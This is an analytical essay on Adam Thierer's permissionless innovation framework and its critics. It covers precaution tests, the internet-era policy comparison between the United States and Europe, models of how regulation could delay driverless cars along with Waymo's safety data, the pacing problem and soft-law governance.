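# Adam Thierer's permissionless innovation framework and its application to AI at the Mercatus Center

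## Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Permissionless innovation is a policy default under which people may try new technologies and business models without prior approval, and government deals with problems if they arise. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, developed the idea into a general framework while he worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He contrasted it with the precautionary principle, which he defines as the view that government should restrict an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. Most of the dispute over the framework concerns how much evidence of danger justifies a restriction in advance, and who has to produce that evidence.

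### Thierer, Mercatus and the phrase

Thierer has spent his career in think tanks. He told the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that he began at the Adam Smith Institute in 1991 after missing out on a parliamentary internship, and that he worked on trade policy before turning to the internet. According to the Mercatus Center's staff biography, *Adam Thierer*, he was a senior fellow at the Heritage Foundation, director of telecommunications studies at the Cato Institute and president of the Progress & Freedom Foundation before becoming a senior research fellow at Mercatus from 2010 to 2022. He later joined the R Street Institute. Mercatus, which dates from 1980, describes itself as a university source of "market-oriented ideas", and its stated mission includes overcoming barriers to free and prosperous lives. Thierer writes as an advocate within that tradition.

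The phrase "permissionless innovation" is older than Thierer's work. CircleID's *Permissionless innovation* (2014) credits it to Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) calls its origin uncertain. He notes that it has circulated in Silicon Valley since the mid-1990s and links it to the saying that forgiveness is easier to get than permission, which people often attribute to the navy computer scientist Grace Hopper.

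Cerf was talking about permission from private companies. In remarks that appear in eWeek's *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future*, he said that Google's founders did not have to negotiate with every internet service provider in the world before they launched their search engine. ICLE's *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* originally sought to confine the phrase to government restrictions, but conceded in an update that Cerf meant private impediments. Cerf also supported net neutrality, the rule that carriers must treat all traffic alike. In his usage, a regulation can therefore protect permissionless innovation by stopping carriers from requiring permission.

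Thierer's "permission question" is whether creators must seek the blessing of public officials before they develop and deploy an innovation. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) extended the idea beyond the internet. He complained that internet advocates praised the model for "bits", the information economy, but ignored it for "atoms", the industrial one. His examples included ride-hailing, commercial drones, smart cars, 3-D printing and the home genetic test that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had ordered 23andMe to stop marketing. Extending the model to such products raises the risk of harm, since a faulty car or medical test can injure people in ways that a faulty website rarely does.

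### The argument for the default

Thierer's definitions of the two principles are lopsided. Under the precautionary principle as he states it, developers must prove that they will cause no harm of any kind to people, cultural norms, existing laws or traditions. Under permissionless innovation, experiments go ahead unless someone makes a "compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) repeats both definitions almost unchanged.

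Thierer's case for making permissionless innovation the default starts from the claim that regulators cannot forecast how a fast-moving technology will develop or what people will do with it. A rule written before the product exists therefore rests on guesses about harms that may never appear. He quotes the legal scholars Geoffrey Manne and Joshua Wright, who call the ratio of known to unknown in this area "staggeringly low". But innovators are ignorant too and cannot promise that a product is safe, so ignorance alone supports neither permissionless innovation nor precaution. Thierer also needs a reason to think that going ahead is the better way to learn.

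Thierer takes that reason from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* (1988) attacked "trial without error". Wildavsky argued that if people must know the outcome before they act, they cannot act. Even a milder regime that only makes new things more expensive to try sacrifices some safety, because people depart less often from existing practice and hazards that a new product would have reduced continue to do damage. On this view, a society becomes safer by making mistakes and correcting them. The argument is strongest where failures are small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from, as in Thierer's own example of Thomas Edison's thousands of failed light bulbs.

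Thierer places responses to technological risk on a continuum that runs from prohibition, through anticipatory regulation (licences, permits), to resiliency (education, labelling, self-regulation) and finally adaptation (experience, coping, social norms). He prefers the last two because, in his reading of history, people usually panic about a new technology and then adapt to it. He argues that they panic because they remember vivid disasters better than common accidents, because alarming news sells, and because established firms exploit fear to defend older products. These are good reasons to doubt a fear, but they cannot show that any particular fear is mistaken. Past adaptation is also weak evidence about a harm that would leave no time to adapt.

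The remaining step is to count the unseen opportunity cost of a rule, which is the benefit people forgo because of it. Thierer borrows this idea from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economic writer who urged analysts to look past a policy's visible effects to what would have happened without it. For example, Free World Dialup, an American start-up that carried voice calls over the internet, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for approval to operate free of telephone regulation. The FCC granted it, but took 18 months. Skype's founders had not waited for American approval, and they gained a two-year head start. The story comes from the start-up's own lawyer, and callers got their free service from Skype, so the loss fell more on one firm than on consumers.

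Medical devices make a better case. Thierer cites Tim Chang, a venture capitalist who had never backed a company that needed FDA review. If other investors behave the same way, some devices never reach the application stage. Nobody knows how many of them would have helped patients and how many would have hurt them. Unseen costs in general are real but hard to measure, so an analyst can make the estimate nearly as large or as small as he likes.

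Thierer concludes from these steps that the burden of proof falls on those who want a restriction in advance. They must explain why experiments should stop, and innovators need not show that the experiments are safe. He is less consistent about what would meet this burden. In one place he asks for clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm. Taken strictly, this standard would rule out nearly all ex ante rules (those that apply before release) for truly new technologies, leaving only ex post remedies such as liability. Elsewhere he asks advocates of control to show that the benefits of intervention clearly outweigh the costs of continued experimentation. A well-supported forecast could meet that standard. Because evidence about a new technology is usually limited, the side with the burden usually loses.

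### The ten-point checklist

Thierer and Wilt, in *Permissionless Innovation*, a checklist that shares the book's title, turn the default into advice for policymakers:

1. Declare permissionless innovation the general default.
2. Remove barriers to entry, and relax old rules for incumbents instead of extending them to newcomers.
3. Protect freedom of speech.
4. Keep and expand the immunity of intermediaries, such as platforms and device makers, from liability for what third parties do.
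5. Rely on existing law and on the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case.
6. Wait for insurers and competitors to respond.
7. Push for industry self-regulation and best practices.
8. Educate the public, and give social norms time to evolve.
9. Adopt targeted, limited legal measures for truly hard problems.
10. Put rules through strict benefit-cost analysis, and repeal existing ones that lack a compelling reason within 18 months to two years.

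New legislation comes ninth on the list, after courts, insurers, firms and schools. Much therefore depends on the courts. In the book, Thierer explains that a firm may release a potentially dangerous product without asking permission, but must pay for the damage if a court finds it liable, which gives it a reason to make the product safer. The fourth point on the list weakens that incentive. Thierer and Wilt suggest that makers of general-purpose technologies, including 3-D printers and certain robots, may need limited immunity, arguing that it is almost always more sensible to pursue the person who misuses the device. Pursuing that person compensates the victim only if the victim can find them and they can pay.

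### When precaution makes sense

Readers of the first edition most often asked Thierer exactly when government should regulate in advance. He answered in a new section of the 2016 edition, "When Does Precaution Make Sense?" That edition also added a comparison of American and European policy.

He accepts that it sometimes does. Governments restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas, he points out, as two obvious examples. Where an innovation threatens "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" harm, he would apply at least a light version of the precautionary principle. He calls this narrower rule an "anti-catastrophe principle", a term he takes from *Laws of Fear* (2005) by the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein. An accompanying table adds another condition, that the harm be highly probable, and sets each condition against its opposite:

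| Precaution might make sense when harm is | Precaution generally does not make sense when harm is |
|---|---|
| Highly probable | Highly improbable |
| Tangible (physical) | Intangible (psychic) |
| Immediate | Distant, or on an unclear timeline |
| Irreversible | Reversible or changeable |
| Catastrophic | Mundane or trivial |

Together these make a five-part harm test, though the label is not Thierer's. Each row excludes some harms. Tangibility excludes most complaints about privacy or offence, and immediacy excludes a disease that appears twenty years after exposure. No row covers the many serious risks that are neither highly probable nor highly improbable.

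Thierer uses benefit-cost analysis to decide actual cases, comparing a rule's expected benefits with its expected costs, including the innovation it prevents. He describes the procedure that the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs sets for federal agencies. An agency states the problem, considers alternatives that include not regulating, and estimates the benefits and costs of each, describing in words any it cannot quantify. Thierer complained in 2016 that agencies often neglected this analysis and that the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission were not required to do it. He also wants regulators to count the dangers that a precaution itself creates, and quotes Sunstein, who says it makes no sense to avert one catastrophe by taking steps that risk another. Thierer concludes that the best course after this analysis will often be to do nothing.

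Thierer's demand for calculation is hard to reconcile with the end of the book, where he quotes the writer Clay Shirky's view that freedom is the right thing to want for society, whatever a calculation of net value might show. An advocate who holds that view has a reason to keep permissionless innovation as the default even when the calculation supports restriction.

Thierer objects only to precaution that government imposes on everyone, and thinks it may be far wiser when families, firms and other organisations choose it for themselves. He also finds the case for prudence easier to make for a few technologies, above all human cloning and genetic experimentation, because they bear on what it means to be human. This exception does not come from his five-part test, which would count against a worry about altering human nature because the worry is largely intangible and its timeline is unclear.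 Thierer evidently recognises at least one ground for caution that his criteria leave out.

### Whether all five conditions must hold

Thierer's wording of the conditions for precaution varies. The main text of the 2016 section lists four conditions with no conjunction between them, and the table adds probability. A few pages later he writes of outcomes that are "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic". The ninth point of Thierer and Wilt's checklist specifies harm that is "clear, catastrophic, immediate, and irreversible". In the interview with the R Street Institute, after he had left Mercatus, Thierer joined all five conditions with "and". He said that when a harm meets all five there are "higher grounds" for some variant of precaution, which makes the conditions sufficient together but does not establish that each one is necessary.

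Thierer's own examples conflict with the strict reading. A single bazooka can kill, but it cannot cause a society-wide catastrophe. Any one owner of uranium is not highly likely to cause harm. Harm becomes highly likely only if we consider what would happen if everyone were free to own uranium, and Thierer does not say whether he means the probability of harm from one user or from all users together.

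Suppose a new technology carries a 1% chance of an immediate, physical and irreversible loss of $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $100 billion. Suppose also that a precaution would remove the risk at a cost of $20 billion, including forgone innovation. The precaution passes a benefit-cost test by $80 billion, and it would pass at any probability above 0.2%, where the expected loss equals the cost. But a 1% chance is not "highly probable", so if all five conditions are necessary, the regulator must refuse the precaution even though its expected benefit is five times its cost.

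The refusal has some merit. Estimates of rare disasters are often little better than guesses, and a regulator who may act on any small probability can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough loss. Requiring a high probability prevents this, but it also prevents action on small probabilities that analysts can estimate well, and a small probability deserves attention when the possible catastrophe is large. It is more workable to read the five conditions as factors that strengthen a case for precaution, with benefit-cost analysis deciding the result. This reading fits the uranium example and most of what Thierer writes about method. However, it means that the test no longer gives an answer by itself, and an advocate of regulation who brings good numbers can win without meeting every condition.

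### Strong and weak precaution

A common objection is that Thierer attacks only the strongest form of the precautionary principle. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference, is much weaker. It holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It does not require developers to prove anything harmless, and limiting the measures to cost-effective ones involves some of the weighing of costs and benefits that Thierer demands. Wildavsky's argument that requiring certainty before any trial would stop all action therefore hardly applies to it.

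Thierer knew that the precautionary principle comes in several versions, since his notes quote Sunstein saying so. The strong form does exist in practice. The FDA's review of new drugs and devices, which he calls highly precautionary, holds products back until the agency approves them. His point about unseen costs also applies to the weaker versions, because any measure that delays a product delays its benefits. He differs from the Rio Declaration in how he treats uncertainty. Principle 15 allows a regulator to act on a serious threat before the science is settled, whereas the table in the 2016 edition requires high probability. Thierer is stricter here than Giandomenico Majone, a scholar he cites in support of the catastrophe exception, who also allows precaution where knowledge of causes is too limited for scientific consensus.

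The bioethicist Wendell Wallach makes a different criticism. In *A Dangerous Master* (2015), he writes that promoters of new technologies should directly address public unease about where research is heading, and should not dampen criticism to protect science. Thierer quotes the passage in his preface and says he takes the criticism seriously. He replies that permissionless innovation "is not an absolutist position that denies any role for government" but an aspiration and a starting point for debate, and that "a dose of precautionary policy" may sometimes be necessary. He later warns fellow advocates that a "just-get-over-it" attitude to people's worries is unwise and can be insulting.

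That answers the charge of indifference, but it does less to answer Wallach's case for what he calls upstream governance, meaning more control over how potentially harmful technologies are developed and introduced. Wallach prefers this to regulation that arrives after a technology is deeply entrenched or something major has gone wrong. By then, users, investors and whole industries may depend on the product, making a correction more expensive than it would have been at the start. Thierer's test covers irreversible harm, but a harm can be reversible in principle and still be too expensive to reverse. He therefore has to argue that later correction generally works, and his main evidence is the history of the commercial internet.

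## The 1990s internet and driverless cars as evidence

Commercial use of the internet was once banned. Thierer quotes a 1982 MIT handbook that warned students that commercial email over the ARPAnet, the government network that grew into the internet, was "both anti-social and illegal". During the ban, the network served mainly academics, engineers and officials. After the US government lifted it, web browsers, online shops, search engines and social networks spread quickly. Thierer treats the ban as a clear case of unseen loss, since the people who imposed it could not have imagined what they were preventing.

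### The American decisions

Thierer credits the boom to a series of federal decisions. Thierer and colleagues say the Clinton administration opened the network to commerce in 1994. Congress then passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which did not extend the rules for older communications and media to the internet. Section 230 of that law protects online intermediaries from liability for what their users post. In its 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a nonbinding policy statement, the administration said that "the private sector should lead" and that governments should "avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce". A 1998 law blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet.

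Section 230 makes the internet an awkward model for Thierer's wider framework because it removed much of the liability that is supposed to replace prior permission. A person defamed in a post can sue its writer but usually not the platform. The internet boom is therefore evidence about a regime with little prior control and little liability afterward. It is much weaker evidence about cars or medical devices, where Thierer relies on the courts to keep producers careful.

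Amazon and eBay were both founded before Section 230 and the Framework existed, so these measures may have helped the companies grow but cannot be why they were founded.

### Europe as the comparison

In 1995 the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive, which restricted how organisations could collect and use personal data. Thierer and colleagues argue that the directive held back targeted advertising, the business on which Google and Facebook grew, and that investors then put less money into European internet firms. As evidence, they cite a 2015 presentation by the venture capitalist Mary Meeker, in which 11 of the top 20 internet companies were American, nine were Chinese, Japanese or South Korean, and none was from the EU.

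The gap is large, but a count of leading companies shows only where they ended up. Skype, which gained its head start by not waiting for the FCC, was a European company founded by a Swede and a Dane, but by 2015 it belonged to Microsoft.

Thierer also cites a 2014 ranking in which nine of the ten most innovative companies were American. The nine include 3M, General Electric and Procter & Gamble, whose success had little to do with internet policy, so some of the American advantage probably has broader causes.

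European law was also less precautionary than the comparison implies. The 1995 directive made many firms notify a data protection authority and provided for prior checks on risky uses of data, but it did not make every start-up prove its service harmless before launch. In 2000 the EU's Electronic Commerce Directive barred member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services. Europe differed from the United States mostly in having heavier rules on data.

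Europe's privacy rules did make online advertising less effective. The economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker, whose work Thierer and colleagues cite, surveyed people who had or had not seen particular banner advertisements. After European countries applied a later privacy directive, from 2002, the advertisements there lost about 65% of their effect on people's stated intention to buy, relative to advertisements elsewhere. This is good evidence that privacy rules can hurt websites that depend on advertising, but it does not measure how many firms Europeans founded or how large those firms became. American companies' advertisements to Europeans also became less effective, so the rules disadvantaged European firms mainly to the extent that those firms depended more on the European market.

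Several other causes could have produced the same gap. American founders had far more venture capital and a single national market where most customers shared a language, while European founders had to work across borders, languages and legal systems to reach as many people. American companies were also ahead before the directive took effect. Member states had until October 1998 to apply it, and Amazon, Yahoo and eBay had gone public by then. Public research funding cannot explain much of the difference, because it built the ARPAnet in the United States but also paid for the European laboratory that produced the World Wide Web. Market size is only a partial explanation, since South Korea has fewer people than Germany and a language few foreigners speak, yet it had a company in the top 20 and Germany had none.

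Thierer and colleagues themselves report a growing consensus that much of the divergence is "fundamentally cultural". They quote the economist Petra Moser, who says that Europeans regard failure as a personal tragedy. Thierer answers that policy can encourage risk-taking by giving entrepreneurs a clear green light. That is plausible, but a risk-averse public may produce both cautious laws and cautious founders, and relaxing the laws would then close only part of the gap.

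China's success is harder to reconcile with the argument. Its internet companies grew under censorship and licensing, behind barriers that kept out many American rivals, so permissionless innovation is not necessary for producing very large internet firms. Thierer's defenders can reasonably reply that Chinese regulators left online shopping and mobile payments relatively free during the years of fastest growth. But China combined that freedom with state control and protection from foreign competition, a combination missing from the comparison between America and Europe.

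### The model of regulatory delay

Thierer tried to quantify the harm that caution about driverless cars could do. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued guidance on automated vehicles, a form of soft law, and raised the possibility of approving each model before sale. Thierer and Caleb Watney, then a fellow at Mercatus, urged the agency to drop the idea in *Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016).

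They pointed out that aircraft certification, which NHTSA had suggested as a model, typically takes three to five years and took eight for the Boeing 787. Since 1985, producer prices had risen 167% for civilian aircraft and 43% for cars, and they thought approval rules must explain part of the difference. They did not estimate how much, or discuss whether approval helps explain why travel on American airlines is much safer per mile than travel by car.

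Their model begins with an S-shaped adoption curve that starts in 2017 and takes 30 years to level off, with automated vehicles displacing 95% of human driving. For each year it multiplies the miles that people drive by 1.106 deaths per 100 million miles, and the automated miles by a lower death rate. Thierer and Watney then slow the curve and count the additional deaths:

| Slowdown | Time to saturation | Additional deaths |
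|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 years | 15,500 |
| 10% | 33 years | 34,600 |
| 25% | 40 years | 112,400 |
| 50% | 60 years | 378,500 |

The rollout times come from dividing 30 years by the fraction of the original speed that remains. A 25% slowdown gives 30/0.75, or 40 years. On these figures, each added year means roughly 10,000 to 13,000 more deaths, so the total increase depends mainly on how many years regulation would add. Thierer and Watney say that nobody can predict this exactly, and they chose the percentages to illustrate a range.

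The second important assumption is that automated cars start out twice as safe per mile as human drivers and become ten times as safe by the end of the original 30 years. Thierer and Watney also assume that each automated car travels 1.5 times as far as a human-driven one, which weakens their case. Replacing a human driver therefore cuts deaths by 25% at first (1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75) and by 85% at the end (1.5 × 1/10 = 0.15). With that much extra travel, a car must be more than 1.5 times as safe per mile to save any lives.

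They based the initial figure on an academic paper and added evidence from Tesla, whose Autopilot had covered 222 million miles with one American death. They conceded that the sample was small. One death in that distance is statistically compatible with a true death rate about twice the average for human drivers. Autopilot also had a human driver supervising it, so its record could not establish how safe a car would be without one.

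In the model, approval slows adoption and has no benefits, such as keeping a dangerous car off the road or making a manufacturer fix a fault. A 10% slowdown causes about 1,050 more deaths a year over 33 years, so a review that prevented more deaths than that would be worth having. Thierer and Watney show the harm delay would cause under their assumptions, but a benefit-cost analysis of the kind Thierer demands from regulators would also have to estimate the benefits of approval.

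Thierer and Watney did answer one objection about risk. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, had said that road tests make guinea pigs of commuters. They replied that the public is already part of an experiment with human drivers, which was killing more than 35,000 Americans a year. The comparison is the right one if the new cars are safer, but Claybrook wanted someone to check that first.

### RAND's case for early deployment

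A better-known study reached a similar conclusion a year later. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios. In one, cars introduced in 2020 are 10% safer than human drivers, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars introduced in 2040 spread faster but save 580,000 lives. Across 500 scenarios, early release always saved more lives in the long term and usually did in the short term.

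This supports Thierer's claim that demanding near-perfection is dangerous. But RAND tested a much stricter policy than premarket approval, because a regulator could approve cars as soon as they were 10% safer than people. The early scenario also has a safety threshold, and someone has to decide whether a car has passed it. If each car travelled 1.5 times as far, as Thierer and Watney assume, a 10% improvement per mile would raise deaths by 35% for each driver replaced (1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35) until the technology improved.

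The RAND model is also a tool for exploring assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017) say in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that it does not predict how fast driverless cars will spread or improve. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, but RAND says this did not influence the work.

The threshold is hard to enforce because of how much test driving it would take to show that a car meets it. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would need to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would take decades or centuries to drive that far. A rule that required such proof from test driving would amount to a ban, which is Thierer's complaint about the precautionary principle. But the calculation also means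 nobody could have known in 2016 whether the first automated cars would be twice as safe as human drivers.

Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and cause more deaths than a delay would, and she did not recommend releasing driverless cars as early as possible. She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

### Waymo's record

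Driverless cars rolled out much more slowly than Thierer and Watney assumed. They had cited plans by Ford and Lyft to have large fleets by 2021, but this did not happen. Premarket approval was not the reason, because NHTSA never received that power. In R Street Institute's *Regulators are eager for driverless cars—and I might lose a bet*, Watney said he had expected "a lot more pushback than we're seeing".

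Federal law did impose some limits. According to Reason's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a manufacturer could deploy only 2,500 vehicles a year under an exemption from standards written for human drivers, and proposed legislation would raise the cap to 90,000. The cap did not limit Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, because its cars kept their steering wheels and pedals.

Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over about 271 million driverless miles, or roughly three fewer per million miles. These data give a firmer basis for estimating the harm from delay than the assumptions of 2016. If a rule made people drive ten million miles that Waymo would otherwise have driven, there would be about 31 more injury crashes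 at that rate.

An independent study by IIHS, an insurer-funded safety institute, found broadly similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the sort people usually report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and Austin had slightly more crashes, on a small sample.

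The record is not yet long enough to settle the question of deaths, which the delay model counts. At the human death rate used in the model, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. The record also has a gap on freeways. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who developed Waymo's comparison, matched human crashes to the same kinds of vehicle, road and location, but Waymo said on an earlier version of its safety page that its human benchmarks are for surface streets.

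Waymo did much of this driving in California, which requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment, plus further approval to carry paying passengers. By Waymo's figures, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for about 150 million of its driverless miles, or 55%. A permit system is evidently compatible with rapid growth and a good safety record. But Waymo opened its first fully driverless public service in Phoenix, under Arizona's much lighter requirements, and nobody knows how much sooner it would have expanded in California without the permits.

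Permits also let California act against particular operators. In October 2023 the state suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her. Waymo kept operating. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Fortune* (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported that several of the cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

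The state imposed the ban in response to behaviour that officials had observed, and only on the roads where Waymo had the least evidence. This is very different from requiring a developer to prove its product harmless before release. Thierer could still object that the state acted before anyone was injured and that some of those trips would go back to human drivers.

Recalls are closer to the ex post system that Thierer prefers, since they deal with faults in vehicles already in use. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported that one of the two recalls still had no fix. Correcting faults after release also depends on good information, which American regulators often lack. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers examined 736 public-road crashes involving vehicles from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies with automation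 engaged. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

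## The pacing problem, soft law and evasive entrepreneurs

Missing mileage data is a small example of regulators knowing less than the companies they oversee. Thierer built the later part of his framework on a broader version of this difficulty, the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and agencies meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, did much to establish the term with a 2011 collection he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Two years earlier, the writer Larry Downes had proposed a "law of disruption", under which technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Thierer had already argued that requiring prior approval is undesirable, and he used the pacing problem to argue that it is also becoming unworkable.

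### Why regulators fall behind

In a 2018 essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer gives three causes of the pacing problem. Inventors can combine chips, sensors, software and wireless networks, all of which keep getting cheaper and better. The public grows attached to the resulting products, which makes it politically hard to take them away. Government has also slowed down, because legislators keep adding rules and seldom remove any. To show the speed of technological change, he cites the cost of sequencing a human genome, which fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades.

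His examples of regulators falling behind are less convincing. Peter Marks, an FDA official, told the *New York Times* that the agency lacked the "bandwidth" to pursue hundreds of rogue stem cell clinics. This is a staff shortage, which a larger budget would ease. Thierer also says that the government's antitrust case against Microsoft was made moot by the market, including the rise of Firefox and Chrome. But Microsoft and the Justice Department settled in 2001, while Firefox appeared in 2004 and Chrome in 2008. The settlement stopped Microsoft from punishing PC makers that favoured rival software, so it may have helped the new browsers.

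In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma, that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows what harm it will do. Thierer connects this to the pacing problem in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018). Wallach would respond by acting early, while Thierer would rely on measures that officials can revise as they learn.

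The claim that regulation is unworkable is in tension with the claim that it does great damage. Thierer and Watney's model of driverless cars assumed that an approval rule could delay adoption by years, and a government that can do that has considerable power over the technology. Thierer (2020) partly resolves this tension in *Evasive Entrepreneurs* by separating technologies "born free" of existing regulation from those "born captive" to it. A social network could launch before any agency had authority over it, whereas a new medical device falls under the FDA's existing authority. The pacing problem therefore applies mainly to technologies born free.

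### Soft law as the substitute

Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Skees (who now publishes as Jennifer Huddleston) and Thierer argued in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018) that soft law was already the dominant way of governing new technology in the United States and would become the norm for many more industries. They used Marchant and Allenby's definition of soft law as arrangements that create "substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable". They call the individual instruments "soft criteria", as Hagemann explains in American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*. Agencies issue some of these, such as guidance documents, advisory circulars, policy statements and opinion letters. Companies, trade associations and academic centres write others, including voluntary standards and codes of best practice.

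In Hagemann's account, these instruments get their legitimacy from the multistakeholder process, in which an agency brings together companies, academics and civil society groups to try to reach consensus. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, has convened many of these meetings.

The 2018 paper's main examples are driverless cars, commercial drones, internet-connected devices and advanced medical technology. The Department of Transportation issued its driverless car guidance in numbered versions, like software, and told companies what they "should consider" rather than what they "must" do. The FDA printed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" on each page of its 2016 guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices. Thierer (2020) concedes in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* that companies tend to follow such recommendations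 anyway because they want to avoid the agency's attention.

The main danger, which follows from that concession, is that an agency with power over a company can get the effect of a rule without the safeguards of rulemaking. To make most binding rules, an American agency must publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. It can issue guidance without most of these steps, and courts often decline to review a document that is formally optional. Thierer's own history includes an example that industry insiders called "regulation by raised eyebrow". For decades the FCC sent broadcasters letters asking about their programmes, and the unstated threat to their licences was often enough to change what they aired.

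Free-market advocates have worried about this too. After Huddleston defended soft law in The Hill (*Is 'soft law' the solution for tech policy problems?*), the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of 'Soft Law' Approach to Tech Regulation* opened with the question of whether regulation of new technology can be voluntary and non-coercive. Hagemann reports that conservatives object to the extra deference soft law gives agencies, while progressives object that it fails to restrain companies.

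Hagemann and colleagues discuss soft law's drawbacks as well as its benefits and suggest ways to restrain the greatest risks. Thierer was more dismissive in his essay for the Technology Liberation Front, where he wrote that the pacing problem makes both kinds of criticism "increasingly irrelevant". This does not follow, because soft law's potential for abuse matters more if officials must rely on it more.

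### Four cases from information technology

In the Jurimetrics article, Thierer examined how soft law had worked in domain names, content and child safety, privacy, and cybersecurity. The article came out in early 2021 in an issue dated fall 2020. It was part of a symposium on lessons for AI, according to Technology Liberation Front's *New Jurimetrics Article* (2021), and drew on dozens of interviews.

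Domain names are Thierer's clearest example of soft law succeeding. In the late 1990s the NTIA began handing management of the internet's naming system to ICANN, a California nonprofit, while keeping oversight through a contract. After two years of international meetings, the contract expired on September 30, 2016. Thierer judges that soft law worked "surprisingly well" because the network stayed open and reliable. He also finds it ironic that a supposedly decentralised process gave one private body a monopoly over the root of the system.

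Voluntary content ratings have a mixed record. Film ratings have lasted since 1968. The video game industry set up its own ratings board in 1994 because lawmakers were threatening restrictions, and Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo built the ratings into their consoles so that parents could block games. Two schemes to label the whole web, PICS and ICRA, failed because few sites labelled themselves, so filters that relied on the labels had to block almost everything or let almost everything through.

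Thierer finds that the history of soft law on privacy is still "in flux". The NTIA's meetings produced a code for mobile apps in 2013 and one for drones in 2016, but privacy groups walked out of its talks on facial recognition. Two technical schemes, P3P and Do Not Track, also failed. He cites the growth of the main association of privacy professionals, from 20,000 members in 2015 to 50,000 in 2019, as a rough sign of progress. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018 and made many organisations appoint data protection officers, so much of that growth may be due to hard law. Thierer acknowledges that companies were also responding to foreign legislation.

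Cybersecurity has relied mostly on soft law. A 2003 statute against spam did little to stop it, while internet providers, security firms and university researchers shared information about attacks and agreed on defences. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary security framework in 2014 and revised it in 2018, and insurers encouraged companies to adopt it by offering lower premiums. Thierer also cites a technical standard for verifying callers, which industry developed, with the FCC's encouragement, to fight robocalls. This soft law led to hard law in December 2019, when Congress passed an act requiring phone companies to adopt the standard.

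Thierer concludes that soft law works better for technical problems than for disputes over values such as privacy and safety, and that enforcing it may require a powerful private body. The second conclusion is more awkward for him, because ICANN could control the domain name system's root and console makers could block a game, but nobody had comparable power over millions of websites.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reached a similar conclusion about environmental soft law. In *Environmental Soft Law As a Governance Strategy*, written for the same symposium, he studied environmental management standards, forest certification and LEED building ratings, and found that soft law "can also be quite limited in what it actually achieves". Thierer replies to such criticism that soft law should be judged against the realistic alternative, which is often no governance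 at all. That is fair where legislation has stalled, but less persuasive for privacy, where California had a binding law in effect by 2020.

### The 2022 extension

Thierer's (2022) report for the American Enterprise Institute, *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, developed these findings into a general account of American government. He argued that Congress had become a "nonactor" on technology policy because it lacked staff and time and preferred to leave hard choices to agencies that were themselves overwhelmed. He cited a Deloitte survey that found 68% of federal regulations had never been updated. This suggests neglect, although some of those regulations may still work well.

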